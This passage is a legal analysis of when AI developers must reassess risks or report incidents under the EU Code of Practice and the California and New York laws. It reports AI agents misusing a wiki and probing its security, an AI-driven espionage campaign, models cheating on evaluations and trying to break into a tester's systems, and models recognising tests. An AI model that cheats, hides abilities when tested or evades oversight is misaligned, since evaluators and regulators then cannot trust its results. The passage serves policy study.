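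These dates also depend on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' communications were, although other staff had seen some of the activity. The Code does not say whether a company becomes "aware" when an engineer does or only when a manager does. If only managers counted, poor internal communication would give a company more time. A company that relied on this would have to explain its reporting procedures, because Commitment 9 requires signatories to keep track of relevant information before a serious incident happens.

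### Incidents without measurable harm

Two other OpenAI cases show how unclear the reporting threshold is. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Some of the agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

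On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. As The Next Web points out, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing harm. If the attempts to exploit the site amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after becoming aware of its models' involvement. Otherwise, it may not have had to report at all.

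By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

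The threshold for reassessment can be lower than the threshold for reporting. Even if the wiki incident was not serious enough to report, OpenAI may have had to treat it as a near miss and consider what it showed about similar models already on sale. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have to report the same behaviour only if it met the conditions of the deception case.

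## Does detected misuse oblige a developer to reassess?

Under the Code, a signatory that detects misuse of its model must redo the risk assessment if the misuse materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. None of the five example grounds in Measure 7.6 mentions misuse, so the signatory has to work out whether a case fits one of them. In California and New York, misuse obliges a developer to reassess a model only if the developer promised to do so in its framework. The developer generally has to report misuse only if it has led to harm of a catastrophic kind, and the definition of that harm excludes many cyberattacks that people direct.

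A misuse observation is a developer's finding that someone tried to use its model to cause harm, whether or not they succeeded. Developers make such findings often. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) drew on a year of data about 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, or about 69 a month. No company could carry out a full assessment, with 20 business days of tests, after each finding.

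### Four routes under the Code

Samwald and colleagues list breaches of a model's use restrictions, and incidents arising from them, among the things a signatory might monitor after release. This monitoring must inform the signatory's decision whether to update the Model Report. Detected misuse could oblige the signatory to reassess on four of the grounds in Measure 7.6.

Detected misuse may reveal a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose a man uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, and police arrest him the day before. Patients could have died, so this is a near miss. It is less clear whether it is a near miss when a model refuses to help someone produce a nerve agent. The refusal may have prevented a disaster, or the person may have had no laboratory and so no chance of success. The Code does not specify how likely the serious incident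 must have been for an event to count as a near miss.

Misuse can also show that use of the model has changed materially. The Code's glossary defines use to cover the signatory "or other actors", which includes criminals, so staff can compare the misuse with the expectations in the Model Report. Misuse that the signatory had already predicted does not show a material change. Nor may misuse that only grows in step with the number of users, since the pattern of use is then the same even though the total harm is larger.

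The broadest ground for requiring a reassessment is evidence that the assessment was "materially inaccurate". It works best when the signatory has made a numerical estimate that later events can contradict. However, the Code also lets a signatory express its estimate as a qualitative score, such as "moderate". Almost any amount of misuse short of a disaster is compatible with a moderate risk, so detected misuse is unlikely to show that such an estimate was wrong.

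Finally, the misuse may meet a condition that the signatory wrote down in advance. For example, a signatory could write that its justification would fail if a criminal group used the model to break into a power company. If that happened, it would have to reassess. If its conditions cover only test scores, no misuse can meet them. The AI Office could object to such a list, because a signatory must include the conditions it can reasonably foresee, and a signatory that bans dozens of accounts a month can foresee misuse.

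The grounds in Measure 7.6 are only examples, so misuse that fits none of them could still meet the general test.

### Many small abuses

The Code is hardest to apply when misuse consists of many small abuses. Suppose a company called Rowan estimates in its Model Report that it will ban 50 accounts a month for trying to break into other people's computers. It expects each account to make one attempt and one attempt in 50 to succeed, which makes one successful break-in a month. Nine months later, Rowan is banning 400 accounts a month and one attempt in 20 succeeds, which makes 20 break-ins a month. The victims are small businesses that restore their files from backups within a day.

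None of these break-ins could have become a serious incident, so none was a near miss. The better argument for reassessment is that Rowan's assessment was inaccurate, because it underestimated the number of break-ins by a factor of 20. Rowan could reply that the cyber risk it must assess concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which these were not. But the success rate has risen from 2% to 5%, which suggests the safeguards are getting weaker, and a more capable group could exploit the same weakness.

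Rowan could also say that it bans more accounts because its staff have become better at finding them. That may well be true, but it would mean that the original estimate missed most of the misuse, which is another reason to doubt the assessment.

The six-month update would not help, because Rowan has not changed its model and is therefore exempt, however much the misuse grows.

Fraud is even harder to fit into the Code. It is not among the four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, although a large enough campaign might count as harmful manipulation. When a signatory looks for other systemic risks, it must draw on examples such as risks to economic security. If it reasonably concluded that fraud was not a systemic risk, its Model Report contains no justification for accepting that risk which a wave of scams could undermine. The scams would instead be a reason to return to the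 first step of the assessment and check whether the list of risks is complete.

### Cyberattacks that people direct

Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California and New York laws, only "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is likely to cover misuse of a model through an ordinary account. To count, the misuse must therefore fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

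For cyberattacks and crimes such as theft and extortion, that definition covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Neither statute specifies whose oversight counts.

On a literal reading, the attacker's own oversight counts as oversight, so the clause doesn't cover an attack that a criminal directs step by step, however much damage it does. This is odd, because supervision by someone who wants to cause harm doesn't protect anyone.

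The word "meaningful" leaves room for a broader reading. A criminal who types one instruction and comes back the next day to collect stolen data has hardly overseen the attack. The California Legislature's findings also support this reading, because they refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions and give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example. Malicious use involves a person with malicious intent, so the legislature presumably did not want the clause to exclude every attack that a person starts. The argument is weaker for New York, because the corresponding finding in the State Senate's text mentions neither malicious uses nor hacking.

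But the findings cannot remove the condition altogether. If a human team makes every important decision, the attack is under meaningful supervision in any ordinary sense.

An Attorney General might also rely on the clause covering a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but it seems a poor fit for misuse. When an attacker tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, the developer loses some control over it, but the attacker has evaded that control, and the model is doing what its user asks. If every such trick counted, the condition about human oversight would be almost pointless, because most misuse involves getting past a safeguard.

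### Weapons assistance

The definition of catastrophic risk treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differently. A model only has to provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one. The clause has no condition about human oversight, so it applies even if a person directs every step. The definition would cover a terrorist who closely directed a model to make a nerve agent, but it might not cover one who directed it just as closely to disable a city's water supply.

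Besides being subject to the general exclusion for publicly accessible information, the weapons clause covers only "expert-level" help, which probably rules out help with searching or editing. It also leaves out conventional weapons, so help with building a missile or a bomb does not count unless the weapon carries, for example, a chemical agent.

### How much harm must the misuse cause?

It is unclear whether the harm must actually exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before the developer has to report it.

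Suppose a man makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model and releases it at a railway station. The wind disperses most of it, and three people die. On a strict reading, the catastrophic risk did not materialise, because the risk was that more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured, and that did not happen. On a looser reading, the foreseeable risk of mass death materialised when the man made the weapon, and the three deaths are "harm resulting from" that materialisation.

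The strict reading fits the rest of the definition better. Two other kinds of critical safety incident require only "death or bodily injury", which shows that the legislatures set a low threshold when they wanted one. A court may also hesitate to penalise a company for failing to report an event that falls below the only figures in the statute. The looser reading fits the purpose better, because both legislatures wrote in their findings that timely reports should inform the authorities of "emerging risks". Authorities will not learn much about those risks if developers report only attacks with more than 50 victims. A cautious developer would therefore report the three deaths.

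The gap is wider when nobody is hurt. Suppose a developer's staff discover the same man's plan before he can carry it out, and police arrest him. Because no harm has occurred, the developer has no critical safety incident to report in either state. The 24-hour duty to alert the authorities also requires a critical safety incident, so it does not clearly apply either. These statutes do not require the developer to call the police, though other laws might, and any responsible developer would.

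The developer also does not have to address the weakness that the man exploited. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use yet have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is true of the statute's own requirements. ARI acknowledges that companies must keep the commitments in their frameworks but argues that nothing requires those commitments to be adequate.

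The DFS office could use its rulemaking power to ask developers for regular figures on the accounts they ban, but this would not oblige them to redo their risk assessments.

### The reporting rule New York dropped

The RAISE Act as first passed would have required developers to report much more misuse. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy of that version, defines a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event that give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four include unauthorised use of a frontier model and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which would include a filter that stops working. A large developer would have had 72 hours to disclose a safety incident.

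This rule would have covered the man with the nerve agent even if the police had arrested him before anyone was hurt. He used the model in a way its developer did not allow, and the expert-level help he obtained shows that the risk was higher than the developer had thought.

The rule had weaknesses too. The bill did not define "unauthorised". Someone who uses stolen login details is plainly unauthorised, but a company could argue that a paying customer who breaks its terms of use is still an authorised user. The increased risk also had to be a risk of "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Unless the harm involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it had to come from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention", much the same condition as in the present law.

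That condition would have mattered less than it does now. A developer had to report evidence of increased risk, and an attack directed by a person can be good evidence that the model could soon carry out a similar one alone.

The bill applied a "probable consequence" test to harm inflicted by a person who misuses a model. It also required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. New York's amendment dropped these conditions, which made it easier to connect a developer with a catastrophe, but it also removed most of the reports that might have given warning of one.

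The amended Act still has a test based on increased risk, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer, not when a person does, even to get help with a weapon.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

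Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and later approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen login details, and decided which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which is about 1% to 14% of the combined time.

The AI Act's duties had applied for only about six weeks when Anthropic detected the campaign, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Anthropic did not name the model in its report, and it may have been old enough to qualify for the AI Act's later deadline for existing models. The campaign is still a good test of what the texts would require today.

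The case for a reassessment under the Code would be strong. The successful break-ins may themselves be serious incidents, if a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to count as one. If not, they are probably near misses, because the attackers' access to government agencies and large companies could have led to something worse.

The case that the model's use had materially changed is even stronger, and Anthropic would struggle to dispute it. The company called the operation "a fundamental shift in how advanced threat actors use AI" and a significant escalation from intrusions it had reported earlier, in which people were much more closely involved.

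Whether the campaign showed that Anthropic's assessment was inaccurate depends on what the company had predicted. Anthropic wrote that it had expected such abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. If a signatory had predicted in its Model Report that the abilities would take two more years to develop at this scale, the campaign would contradict that prediction. But the model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, so the campaign could also support a moderate estimate of the risk.

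Under SB 53, Anthropic would not have had to report the campaign. People decided whom to attack, whether to go ahead and what to steal, and a few minutes spent on those decisions may be more meaningful human involvement than hours of technical work. An Attorney General could respond by quoting Anthropic's own description of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". But even if a court accepted that argument, nothing suggests that the campaign injured anyone or caused damage approaching $1 billion.

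The original RAISE Act might have required a report. The use was unauthorised if breaking Anthropic's rules was enough to make it so, and how much work the model did alone is evidence that it could cause more harm with less supervision. Anthropic could have objected that the group's success in a handful of 30 cases did not show an increased risk of harm on the scale the bill required.

In response, Anthropic banned the accounts, informed the authorities and affected organisations, improved the classifiers that look for malicious cyber activity, and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also applied what it had learned to its policies on cyber harm. The report does not mention a new risk assessment or a changed estimate of the model's risk. Anthropic may have reassessed the risk privately, but it published only an account of the attack.

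### What happened to the pattern afterwards

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes how this campaign's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. An activist with stolen access keys, criminals seeking money and a state spy each ran campaigns against several victims. Anthropic estimates that these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

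This matters under the Code because cyber offence, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". If a signatory accepted the risk partly because it assumed that only skilled teams could run such campaigns, evidence of this kind undermines its justification, even if no single case was a near miss.

The report also shows how the condition about human oversight could become easier to meet. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had automated much of its work, and the person behind it stepped in mainly to refine the automation. People supervised the 2025 campaign more closely, approving each escalation. In most of the cyber operations in the report, however, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data,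 so a developer could argue that they provided meaningful oversight.

### Biological research in 2026

The same threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Much of the work could also lead to vaccines or medicines, so it is hard to decide whether a case is misuse.

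In a case discovered in May 2026, a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service spent several weeks using Claude to plan research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plans involved a form of the virus with greater potential to cause a pandemic. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of request on its stronger models, so the researcher could use only two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and that the stronger models would have given much more help.

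On its own, this case would probably not oblige a signatory to reassess. The research was at a very early stage, so it would be hard to call the case a near miss. The filters on the stronger models worked as intended. The weaker models gave limited help, as Anthropic had expected from its understanding of their abilities, so the case may support the existing risk assessment.

The case does show a gap in the Code's regular updates. The filters led the researcher to use the weakest models, but the six-month update covers only a signatory's most capable ones. A company's older models may therefore attract more misuse just as they drop out of the regular schedule.

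California and New York would not require a developer to report the bird-flu case, because nobody was harmed and clerical help is not "expert-level assistance". The original RAISE Act would probably not have required a report either, because limited help from a weak model is poor evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Two other cases, involving researchers working on venoms and toxins, are a better argument for reassessment. The filter let most of their requests through by design, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably tell good intentions from bad ones in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

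If a signatory's Model Report had said that a filter was enough to make this risk acceptable, and the signatory then reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, it would have reasonable grounds to believe that its justification had failed. If the justification concerned only novices and known weapons, as the signatory might argue, it would have been incomplete from the start, because the Code's description of the risk also covers significantly increasing the impact that malicious actors can achieve.

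Anthropic banned accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company has clearly changed its view of which safeguards are sufficient. It had also launched recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with stronger restrictions on biology. It says it added those restrictions because tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, so they are not evidence that misuse led to a reassessment. The report does not announce a revised risk assessment for any of the models involved.

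### When misuse reveals a new kind of risk

Anthropic's threat report comes closest to describing a reassessment in its discussion of conventional weapons. Anthropic found people in China, Russia and Yemen using Claude for weapons work, a category absent from its earlier threat reports. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

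While preparing the report, Anthropic's researchers developed new tests of how well models can help with conventional weapons and with locating people from fragments of information, and found that models were steadily improving. Developing tests for a newly observed danger is an important part of reassessing a risk, but Anthropic does not claim to have redone the full assessment of any model.

The Code might have required more. A working rocket could have killed people, so the failed launch may be a near miss, but the link between the model's help and any deaths would have been indirect. Conventional weapons are also not among the Code's four mandatory risks, so, as with fraud, the signatory may first have to decide whether to add the risk to its list. The California and New York laws do not appear to apply, because their weapons clause does not cover a conventional rocket, people were directing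 the work, and there is no sign of any deaths or damage. The original RAISE Act would not have covered the case either, because its definition of critical harm also left out conventional weapons.

### The cases compared

The table compares the Code's duty to reassess with the states' duty to report, because neither state law would require a reassessment in any of these cases unless the developer's framework did. It assumes that the regimes applied at the time and that the model was large enough to be covered.

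| Case | Code: must the signatory reassess? | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: must the developer report? | RAISE Act as first passed: would it have had to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign reported in November 2025 | Arguable, with a strong case | No | Arguable |
| Bird-flu research on weaker models | No, on its own | No | No |
| Guidance software for a rocket that failed | Arguable | No | No |
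| Rowan's 20 small break-ins a month | Arguable | No | No |
| Misuse that harms nobody but meets a condition in the Model Report | Clear | No | Arguable |
| Nerve-agent plot with expert-level help, stopped by police | Clear | No | Clear |
| The same plot, with three deaths | Clear | Arguable | Clear |
| The same plot, with 60 deaths | Clear | Clear | Clear |

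## Does new outside research oblige a developer to reassess?

Under the Code, a signatory must reassess a model if outside research materially undermines the signatory's reasons for accepting the model's risks. The research need not concern that model. For example, it can be enough for a university team to show that a widely used test the signatory relied on is misleading. California and New York impose no such duty. Research matters there mainly once it has become a standard or best practice that a developer includes in its framework. A new publication can reduce the risks that count under the two statutes, because they exclude information that is already public.

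### Which research counts?

The last of the five example grounds in Measure 7.6 covers outside developments that materially undermine the "external validity" of past tests, materially improve the state of the art in testing, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate (Samwald et al.).

A test has external validity if its results reliably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. A driving test in an empty car park might measure parking skill accurately but be a poor guide to how someone drives on a motorway. A signatory can demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting how the test conditions differ from real ones.

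Suppose a company called Maple gives its model 200 short office tasks and orders it to stop halfway through each one. The model always stops, and Maple relies on this result in its Model Report. A year later, researchers find that similar models often ignore the same order in tasks lasting many hours, and Maple's customers now use its model for tasks that long. Maple's result was accurate for short tasks but is no longer a good guide to real use. Maple therefore has reasonable grounds to doubt its justification, even though nobody has tested its model on long tasks.

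The Code distinguishes external validity from internal validity, which is the accuracy of the results within the test itself. A scoring error or a leaked answer key damages internal validity. Measure 7.6 does not mention internal validity, but a serious error of this kind would suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

### How does a signatory learn of new research?

| Source | What the signatory must do | When |
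|---|---|---|
| Information not tied to one model (Measure 3.1) | Search for it, using methods such as literature reviews, market analyses, forecasts and expert interviews | When analysing each risk |
| Official bodies (Measure 2.1) | Take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts and initiatives the AI Office has endorsed | When listing possible risks |
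| Independent evaluators (Measure 3.5) | Give them free access to the model and publish criteria for selecting them | While the model is on the market |
| Research papers and media reports (Measure 9.1) | Review them for information about serious incidents | Throughout the model's life |
| The state of the art (Measure 1.3) | Keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art" | Whenever the framework needs an update |

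The Code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of an initiative that the AI Office could endorse. A university paper has no such status, but a signatory should still find it in a literature review if it is relevant to the risk.

Measures 2.1 and 3.1 describe steps in a full assessment, so they do not expressly require a signatory to keep reading the literature between assessments. An unchanged model is exempt from the six-monthly update, so it could go years between assessments. A paper that nobody at the company has read also does not trigger the deadline for an update.

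Two other duties narrow the gap. A signatory could hardly fulfil its duty to monitor a released model while ignoring published research on it. It must also keep its framework state-of-the-art, which requires knowing what the state of the art is. The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the "best practice" that providers accept among themselves. A new test can therefore become part of the state of the art before any company has adopted it. But adding the test to the framework does not in itself oblige the signatory to use it on models it has already assessed.

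### When is an improvement in testing "material"?

Researchers improve their testing methods constantly, and no signatory could redo its assessments after every improvement. The Code doesn't specify how large an improvement must be to require a reassessment.

One argument for a low bar is that a company can't know whether a better method would change its results until it tries that method. Appendix 3 also requires state-of-the-art methods in every full assessment, so an assessment that used a now-outdated method would not meet the Code's standard if the company did it today. The precautionary principle in the recitals also supports a low bar, particularly for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

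The recital on proportionality, however, supports a high bar. Early research findings often turn out to be wrong, so a company that reacted to every new paper would waste much of its specialists' time. A low bar could also discourage companies from inventing better tests, since each one might oblige them to reassess their own models. This would conflict with another recital, which encourages signatories to advance the state of the art in safety.

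A sensible compromise is to try a promising new method in a light evaluation first, and to carry out a full assessment if the result casts doubt on the signatory's justification. The safety margin can absorb small gains from better methods.

Suppose Maple considers the biological risk unacceptable if its model scores 60 on a certain test. It has promised a margin of 15 points, so its justification holds for scores up to 45. The model scored 38 at release. In May researchers publish a prompting technique that adds 4 points, and in September others publish one that adds 6. Either technique alone would leave the score below 45, but the two together would raise it to 48 if their gains are additive. Maple could miss this if it judged each paper separately.

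This approach is harder to apply when the justification rests on a judgment rather than a score. Maple's staff would then have to consider how much of their argument depends on the old method. Even a modest improvement on that method could be material if a single test supports the whole argument. A major improvement might not be material if the company has several other good reasons to accept the risk.

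### How research enters the state laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The RAISE Act lists the same three sources. This requirement is weaker than the Code's state-of-the-art requirement, because a finding counts only after a standards body or the industry has adopted it. A developer could ignore a paper that most researchers accept if most other companies have not acted on it.

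The yearly framework review is a natural time to consider new research, but neither statute requires a developer to do so. A developer that adopts a better test need not apply it to models it has already released unless it has promised to.

SB 53 requires the state, rather than developers, to study new evidence regularly. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The DFS office in New York has a broader task, since its annual reports must cover any developments relevant to the RAISE Act's purposes.

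### Information that is already public

The statutes exclude information available "from a source other than a foundation model", presumably because a model adds little danger by repeating a textbook. But publicly available information changes over time, so a risk can enter or leave the legal definition while the model stays the same.

Suppose that in January 2027 a model can explain a step in making a toxin, and no public source describes that step, so the exclusion does not apply. In June a scientific journal publishes the step. The exclusion then covers the model's explanation, even though the model is as helpful to a poisoner as before. If the journal withdraws the article in October and no copies remain accessible, the exclusion ends. The statutes neither require the developer to track these changes nor specify whether the relevant date is that of the model's release, its answer or the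 harm.

Other AI models do not count as public sources, so the exclusion would not widen if a rival released a free model that provides the same information. But if someone used that model to write a web page explaining the step, the page would arguably be a source other than a foundation model. AI-written text could gradually widen the exclusion this way.

It is also unclear how far the exclusion covers help with using public information. A model might collect scattered public facts, arrange them into a plan and correct the user's mistakes. The better reading is that the exclusion does not apply, because no public source offers the plan in a substantially similar form, although the developer could argue that every fact was already public.

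The Code has no such exclusion. Its description of weapons risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which a model can do by making public information easier to use. If a journal published the step in making the toxin, a signatory might revise its estimate of how much its model adds to the danger, but it could not drop the risk from its assessment.

### Tests on which models cheat

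In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a flaw in many tests of AI agents, which is that models can cheat. In AISI's cyber tests, a model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers by hacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI used an AI monitor to search records of the tests for rule-breaking, such as looking up solutions online or attacking the testing software. Every model AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat. A configuration error made one test impossible to solve, and a model in that test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

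*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes similar behaviour in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. On 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark, NIST identified three instances in which GPT-5 had found a solution online, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for nine other models. The three instances raised GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 percentage points, though undetected cheating could have raised it further.

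Under the Code, this flaw often would not require a reassessment. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. If a signatory accepted a model's cyber risk despite an inflated score, the correct score strengthens its justification.

The result changes if the signatory used the inflated score as a benchmark for another model. Suppose Maple's large model solved 20 of 40 tasks, three of them by finding the answers online, and its small model solved 19 without doing so. Maple treated the small model as "similarly safe or safer" because it scored lower. Without those three tasks, the large model's score is 17, so the comparison no longer supports the reduced assessment. Unless Maple can show that the difference is negligible or does not materially increase the risk, it must find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

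Cheating may also reveal a tendency to break rules, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of a model. A signatory that had assumed its model would respect limits during long tasks would have grounds to reassess that risk, even if the model's cyber score turned out to overstate its ability.

The AI Office might not notice the problem from a Model Report. A signatory must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, but if a model cheated in 7.5% of attempts, five samples would include a case of cheating only about a third of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

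Neither state law would require a developer to repeat the tests. A post on a government agency's research blog is not a national standard, and reading test records is not an industry-consensus best practice until companies commonly do it.

### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about which kind it was reading. On a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The top score means that, given one random record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

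These figures measure recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed how models behaved on safety tests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stating that they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

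In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often say it believed it was in a safety evaluation. This is mildly reassuring, but Li and colleagues warn that models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

How much this research matters to a signatory depends on its justification for accepting the risk. Suppose Maple accepted the risk of losing control of its model because the model never sabotaged its work in 500 simulated tasks. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the simulations, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. If Maple accepted the cyber risk because a separate filter blocks dangerous requests, the model's awareness of tests matters much less.

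Evidence of recognition alone would probably require Maple to investigate rather than begin a full assessment at once. Its staff could make the simulations more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model began to sabotage its work, Maple would have to reassess. If Maple had no practical way to check, its justification would depend on an assumption that outside research had put in doubt, and a full assessment would be the safer course.

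Maple could also object that the problem is not new. The Code, published in July 2025, already defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and it requires testing methods that minimise this risk. A paper confirming the problem would not undermine Maple's Model Report if Maple had measured its model's awareness of being evaluated and allowed for it in the report. If Maple had ignored the problem, the paper would reveal a weakness that was there from the start.

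California and New York would not require a reassessment. If a developer discovered that its own model had hidden a dangerous ability during an ordinary skills test, it might have to report a critical safety incident involving deception. A general study of whether models recognize tests would not trigger that reporting duty.

### A trial that found little uplift

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's ability to do something. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters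 switched off.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Pooling results across tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

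If a signatory based its risk estimate on forecasts like these, the trial suggests that the estimate was too high. It also casts doubt on the external validity of written biology tests, because models that do well on them gave novices only modest help in a real laboratory. Read literally, the last ground in Measure 7.6 covers this. But it doesn't undermine the signatory's reasons for accepting the risk, so the better view is that the Code doesn't require a reassessment.

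The signatory might want to use the trial to justify weaker safeguards. If its justification relied on those safeguards, it would first need to do a full assessment. The trial would provide limited support for the change, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

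The trial would not require action under either state law, but its design helps show how the public-information exclusion could work. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, so the internet-only group had access to roughly what the statutes treat as public. Comparing this group with the one that had AI models therefore measures what models add to public sources. The group with AI models made modestly more progress, which suggests that a model can help people even when much of the information is available elsewhere.

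If researchers later repeated the experiment with newer models and 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6% of the internet group, a signatory that had relied on the first trial to accept the risk would have to reassess.

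## How would anyone know that a due reassessment was skipped, and what follows?

A skipped reassessment leaves few public traces. In Europe, the AI Office can demand the company records that would reveal it, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California and New York rely more on published documents and on employees who speak up, and their penalties are far smaller. But if the company missed a deadline in its own framework, a state attorney general may find the violation easier to prove than European regulators would.

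### What would a signatory's records show?

Each updated Model Report must have a version number, a date and a changelog, which show which reassessments a signatory has done. A skipped reassessment appears only as a missing update, so the AI Office needs other information to compare the reports with.

A company's own reports can provide some evidence that it skipped a reassessment. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. Suppose a company writes in March that it plans to let its model operate customers' computers. If it launches the feature in June without sending an updated report, the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask whether it reassessed the risks. The AI Office can also compare incident reports with Model Reports. A signatory that reported three serious incidents but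 never updated its Model Report would have to explain why none of them required an update.

Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their tests, the results and their safeguards for at least ten years after releasing the model. They must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. The most useful evidence would be the record of a decision not to reassess. Signatories must keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessments so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code, but the text sets no clear retention period for these records. Their purpose is to let the AI Office check what the company did, so a company would have a weak argument if it claimed that it could delete the minutes of a meeting after a year.

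A signatory also need not keep its records of decisions in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but it lets a company write a tidy explanation long after the event. The AI Office would learn more from the original, dated messages and minutes.

If the AI Office asks to see the yearly framework assessment, it should also find any missed reassessment there. An outsider who finds no new public summary of a Model Report cannot tell whether the company had no reason to reassess, reassessed without publishing anything, or skipped a reassessment that was due.

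### What can the states see?

In California and New York, anyone can read a large developer's framework and its reasons for changing it, so a reader can find a promise to reassess and notice if the developer later deletes it. Finding out whether the developer kept the promise is harder, because neither state requires developers to publish a new assessment of an unchanged model.

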